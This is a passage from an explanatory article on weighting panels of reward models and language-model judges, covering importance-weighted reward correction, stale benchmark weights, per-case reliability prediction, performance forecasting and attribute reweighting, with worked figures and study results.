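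In practice the raw weights are too extreme. If two 50-word answers each become 10% more likely at every word, the pair's weight is 1.1¹⁰⁰, or almost 14,000, and a few such pairs would determine the fit. Ackermann and colleagues therefore cap the ratio and raise it to the power 0.001. By their formula, no pair can have a weight above 1.003, and a pair that has become a billion times less likely keeps 98% of its original weight. So the correction they tested on language models is a very mild version of the one in the theory.

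The table shows the share of prompts where the trained model's answer beat a reference answer, as judged by a larger reward model in place of human raters. "Standard" is PPO, a common RLHF algorithm, and "corrected" is the new method, run with three reward models in turn. The last column shows a rival method that fits the reward model to new outputs.

| Task and model | Standard | Corrected | Refitted to new outputs |
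|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 73.6% | 57.1% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 89.6% | 72.8% |
| Chatbot, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 24.5% | 23.6% |
| Chatbot, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 69.5% | 60.8% |

These figures measure the trained language model, so they don't show how much more accurate the reward model became. Much of the gain came from step 5. In a separate test with a single run per method, standard training won 59.6% of comparisons. Changing only the reference point of the penalty raised this to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. The remaining 4.2 points are not much larger than the variation between repeated runs in the main experiment. The weights were so flat that it is unclear how much the correction itself contributed. The full method took 19% longer than standard training.

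The rival method, which Hao Lang, Fei Huang and Yongbin Li published in 2024, retrains the reward model on outputs from the current model without asking people for labels. For each prompt, it samples ten answers and groups those with the same meaning. If the largest group has enough answers, the method treats one of them as better than an answer from another group. Current outputs are the right ones to train on, but they are useful only if the labels are sound, and these labels rest on the assumption that the model's most frequent answer is the better one. When Ackermann and colleagues rebuilt the method from its description, it did worse than standard training in three of the four tests.

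### A panel weighted before training

When developers combine several reward models and weight them by benchmark scores from before the training run, the run itself makes those scores stale. The most heavily weighted models are affected most, because the training algorithm searches for answers that score well on the combined reward, and those models' mistakes raise that reward the most.

A simple model shows the size of the effect. Suppose each reward model's score is the true quality of an answer plus an independent error with variance σᵢ², and the system picks the answer with the highest combined score out of 100. If errors and quality follow normal distributions, member i overrates the chosen answer by an amount proportional to

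wᵢ σᵢ².

Inverse-error weights make this product equal for all members, so no member's errors dominate. But they do so only while the variances are current.

Suppose two reward models have error variances of 0.5 and 1 on the benchmark, measured on a scale where true quality has a variance of 1. Their benchmark results give them weights of two thirds and one third. With these weights, the chosen answer is on average 2.17 standard deviations better than a typical one, compared with 2.14 under equal weights. If the first model's error variance rises to 2 on the new outputs and the weights stay the same, the first model overrates the chosen answer four times as much as the second does, and the answer's true quality falls to 1.77. Equal weights would give 1.90. The stale weights therefore lose 0.12 relative to equal weights, after gaining 0.03 while the benchmark results were accurate.

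None of these studies tests time decay of weights for judges or reward models whose inputs are changing. Time decay would not help a panel weighted by a single benchmark, because all the results have the same date and decay would shrink them equally. It requires new labelled outputs, collected from the model at intervals during training.

If new labels are too expensive, the panel could apply step 3 of the correction to its members' track records. It would keep the old test pairs, weight each one by how likely the current model is to write it, and estimate a member's accuracy as

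Σ wⱼ xⱼ / Σ wⱼ

where xⱼ is 1 if the member judged pair j correctly and 0 otherwise. The record is then worth about as much as

(Σ wⱼ)² / Σ wⱼ²

equally weighted results. If ten out of 1,000 test pairs have a weight of 50 and the others have 0.1, the whole record is worth only about 14 results. An old benchmark can therefore say little about outputs that differ greatly from its own, however cleverly the panel weights it.

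### Predicting reliability for each case

Jury-on-Demand, a system described by Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) in *Who Judges the Judge?*, weights its ten language-model judges differently for every text. The judges score summaries and answers based on retrieved documents. Li and colleagues collected texts that people had already scored, and labelled a judge's score as good if it was close enough to the human one. They trained a separate model for each combination of judge, task and quality measure to predict whether the judge's score would be good, using features of the text such as its length, readability, number of names and a numerical summary of its topic.

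For a new text, the system picks the K judges with the highest predicted reliability and averages their scores, weighting each score in proportion to its judge's predicted reliability. For example, predicted reliabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 give weights of 39%, 35% and 26%. Because the weights are fairly even, the choice of judges matters more than their exact weights.

This helps most clearly with long answers. Judges had to decide whether the retrieved documents supported an answer, and all of them did worse as answers got longer. Gemini 2.0 Flash did about as well as other judges on short answers but gave top marks to many long answers that the documents didn't support. The system rarely picked it to judge long answers. A single average record would have combined its results on short and long answers.

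Li and colleagues measured agreement with human scores by Kendall's tau, the share of pairs of texts that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. On this task, the system reached 0.68, compared with 0.58 for a plain average of all ten judges and 0.63 for the best single judge. Without ties, these figures would mean agreement on 84%, 79% and 82% of pairs. Fixed weights fitted by regression reached 0.65, so most of the improvement over the plain average came from learning which judges were good. Choosing judges case by case added only 0.03.

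The main experiments split the texts at random, so the predictors had seen similar texts from the same sources. A harder test left out one source at a time and tested the system on it without using any of its labels. The system beat a fixed jury on six of the seven sources, for example by 0.63 to 0.53 on one set of summaries, but lost by 0.63 to 0.68 on SummEval. A reliability predictor can therefore carry over to new kinds of text, but whoever runs the panel can't tell beforehand where it will fail.

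### Looking up similar situations

Instead of training a predictor, a panel can search its records for similar cases. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Remember and Reweight*, do this for debates in which three language-model agents answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own over three rounds. After each practice debate, an agent stores the question, all the answers, the level of agreement and who was right. In a new debate, it retrieves the stored situations that most resemble the current one and estimates the reliability of agent j as

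cⱼ = Σ sₖ xₖ / Σ sₖ.

Here sₖ is the similarity between agent j's current answer and its answer in stored case k, and xₖ is 1 if that earlier answer was right. This is a track record weighted by similarity instead of by a discount factor. If the similarities are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 and the agent was right in the first and third cases, its reliability is 1.2 / 2.0, or 0.6.

The system uses this number to label an agent's answer as high confidence (above 0.55) or low confidence (below 0.45), and the other agents read the label along with the answer. When few cases are retrieved, the label can depend on a single result. For example, if five cases are equally similar, three correct answers give a high-confidence label and two give a low-confidence one. The search also tends to favor past debates that ended well, which may make agents look more reliable than they are.

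Jin and colleagues tested the method on four sets of questions. It raised average accuracy over an ordinary debate from 57.1% to 60.7% for Qwen2.5-7B, from 77.1% to 78.0% for Qwen3-8B and from 48.4% to 50.5% for Gemma 3 4B. Without the confidence marks, the accuracies were 58.5%, 76.8% and 47.9%. The marks were especially useful when most agents started with a wrong answer. On engineering questions of this kind, agents with a correct answer abandoned it 41% of the time without the marks and 25.5% with them.

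One of the four tests included a change of conditions, as its stored debates came from easier mathematics problems than those in the test. The confidence marks still added between 0.8 and 2.9 points, so similar cases can be informative even when they aren't close matches. But the memory was fixed before testing, and Jin and colleagues warn that it may lose value if later tasks are very different.

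### Forecasting which member will do well next

The methods above learn from the case itself, but *Context-Aware Inference via Performance Forecasting in Decentralized Learning Networks* (Pfeffer, Kruijssen and colleagues, 2025) also uses the order in which results arrive. It studies Allora, a network that combines price predictions from independent participants. Allora ordinarily weights participants by an exponentially discounted average of their past performance, with a discount factor of 0.9, or a half-life of 6.6 rounds. The paper's alternative is a model that forecasts how well each participant will perform in the next round, based on their recent results, market data and any regular cycles in their performance. The network then gives more weight to those forecast to perform best.

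Time decay can miss regular cycles in a member's performance. Suppose a member scores 1 in every tenth round and 0 in the others. Its discounted average is about 0.15 just after a good round, when nine bad rounds are coming, and falls to 0.06 just before the next good one. Time decay therefore gives the member the least weight when it is about to do well. In a noisy version of this test, a forecasting model that accounted for cycles identified the good rounds, while one without that information largely missed them.

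Pfeffer and colleagues also simulated a price with rising, falling and flat periods. Three of the ten members each predicted well in one kind of period. The average logarithm of the squared error was 0.57 with forecast-based weights and 1.09 with discounted weights, which lagged at the start of each trend. The simulation compares forecast-based weights directly with time decay, but it favors the forecast-based weights because the periods were short and each of the three members did well under conditions that the model could recognize.

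The advantage was much smaller with real data. Six members predicted the price of the cryptocurrency ether every five minutes for three weeks in June 2025. Forecasting a member's performance relative to the others usually worked slightly better than the discounted weights, but forecasting its absolute error did not consistently beat them.

The forecasting model still requires a choice of window, which now applies to its training data. Models that predicted a member's performance relative to the combined prediction did best when trained on the last 1,000 rounds, about three and a half days, and got worse with 3,000 or 5,000. Models that compared members only with each other did best with 3,000 rounds. Pfeffer and colleagues suggest that older data hurts when members have since retrained their models or the combined prediction has changed.

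### Refitting only the weights

A judge's verdicts can also become outdated because a panel's users start to want something different, such as shorter answers. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the judge may then need only new weights on attributes such as clarity, correctness and detail. In the study, 21 judges compared 50,013 pairs of answers, both overall and on 87 such attributes. When two judges disagreed about which answer was better overall, they still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons analysed, so much of their disagreement was about which attributes mattered most.

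The method leaves the judge and its attribute comparisons alone and replaces its overall verdict with a formula. The probability that answer A is better is

1 / (1 + exp(−(b + Σ wₖ dₖ)))

where dₖ records which answer has more of attribute k, and the weights wₖ and the constant b come from labelled examples of the standard that users want. These are weights on attributes within one judge, but a panel could fit weights on its members in the same way.

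Cao and colleagues fitted separate weights for each of 17 data sources, using three quarters of the pairs. On the remaining quarter, average agreement with the reference labels rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, and all 21 judges improved. In one source, the answers differed so clearly in style that the labels were easy to predict. Without that source, the average gain was 4.0 points instead of 5.5.

They tested smaller numbers of labels on four judges and compared the results with fine-tuning, which changes the judge's own parameters. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points.

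| Method | Labels per source | Average change | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| New weights | 32 | +0.4 | −0.8 to +2.2 |
| New weights | 128 | +1.9 | +1.1 to +2.9 |
| New weights | 256 | +3.2 | +1.7 to +4.1 |
| New weights | All | +4.8 | +3.5 to +5.7 |
| Fine-tuning | 256 | −0.1 | −2.1 to +1.9 |
| Fine-tuning | All | +5.6 | +1.6 to +9.2 |

With 256 labels per source, new weights achieved about two thirds of their full gain, while fine-tuning produced no gain on average. With 32 labels, two of the four judges got slightly worse. A panel can therefore adapt to a new standard with a few hundred labels, but fine-tuning was better for three of the four judges when all the labels were used. Besides labels, the panel needs 174 model calls for each pair of answers, because it makes 87 comparisons in both orders.

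The right weights depend heavily on the data source. Longer answers tended to win in one of the 17 datasets and lose in another. If users' preferences shifted from the first pattern to the second, old labels would wrongly favor longer answers, even if the answers being compared stayed the same.

### Should relevance replace recency?

The best argument for weighting past results by relevance is that old conditions return. Suppose the strongest of the three judges is 90% accurate on computer programs but only 60% on essays, and the other two are 70% accurate on both. The strongest judge should be able to overrule the other two on programs but not on essays. With one undiscounted record for both subjects, its accuracy settles at 75%, which is too low to overrule them, and the panel is 3.2 percentage points less accurate on programs as a result.

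How much time decay helps depends on how often the subject changes. If it changes every 500 cases, a discount factor of 0.98 reduces the extra mistakes from 16 per 1,000 cases with the undiscounted record to about four. Those four occur because the judge keeps its veto for about 10 essays too long and needs about 84 programs to regain it. But if the subject changes every 50 cases, the discounted accuracy never rises above about 82%, below the 84.5% required for the veto, and time decay does no better than the undiscounted record. A separate record for each subject avoids all of these mistakes once it is long enough, whatever the order of the cases.

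Weighting past results by relevance doesn't protect against changes in the judge itself. If an update lowers the judge's accuracy on programs to 60%, its old results on programs are still the most similar cases on record, and they now support a stale veto. New results on programs slowly correct such a record, but a trained predictor such as the one in Jury-on-Demand would go on predicting the judge's old accuracy until someone retrained it.

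Reliability predictors therefore need time decay or regular retraining. *VERA* (Xu, Razak and colleagues, 2026) builds this into a judge that learns from new labels in batches. The method predicts whether a verdict is right from the judge's activations, the numbers its network computes just before it answers. For each possible verdict, it subtracts the average activations when that verdict was wrong from the average when it was right. The more closely a new verdict's activations align with this difference, the more reliable the method rates it.

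Training the judge changes its activations, so the old differences stop fitting. Xu and colleagues recompute them at intervals and blend old and new:

v ← γ v_new + (1 − γ) v_old.

This applies exponential discounting to the predictor instead of the judge's record, with a factor of 1 − γ for each refresh. The 14-billion-parameter judge scored 70.2% on difficult instruction-following cases from LLMBar, compared with 57.1% for the best alternative training method. Training also used the predictor to choose which mistakes to correct most strongly and which old cases to train on again, so the comparison doesn't show how much the refresh contributed.

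Combining relevance with calendar-based decay can leave very little evidence. If a panel has 1,000 results spread evenly over a year and a tenth of them resemble the current case, filtering by relevance alone leaves about 100. A 30-day half-life reduces those to the equivalent of about 12 new results. Discounting only the results from before the judge's last known change preserves more evidence, because all the relevant results from its current version keep their full weight.

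Unannounced changes need a separate check, which can use the most recent results even if they come from different subjects. The panel can apply the 20-case alarm described earlier to the gap between each judge's predicted reliability and its subsequent accuracy.
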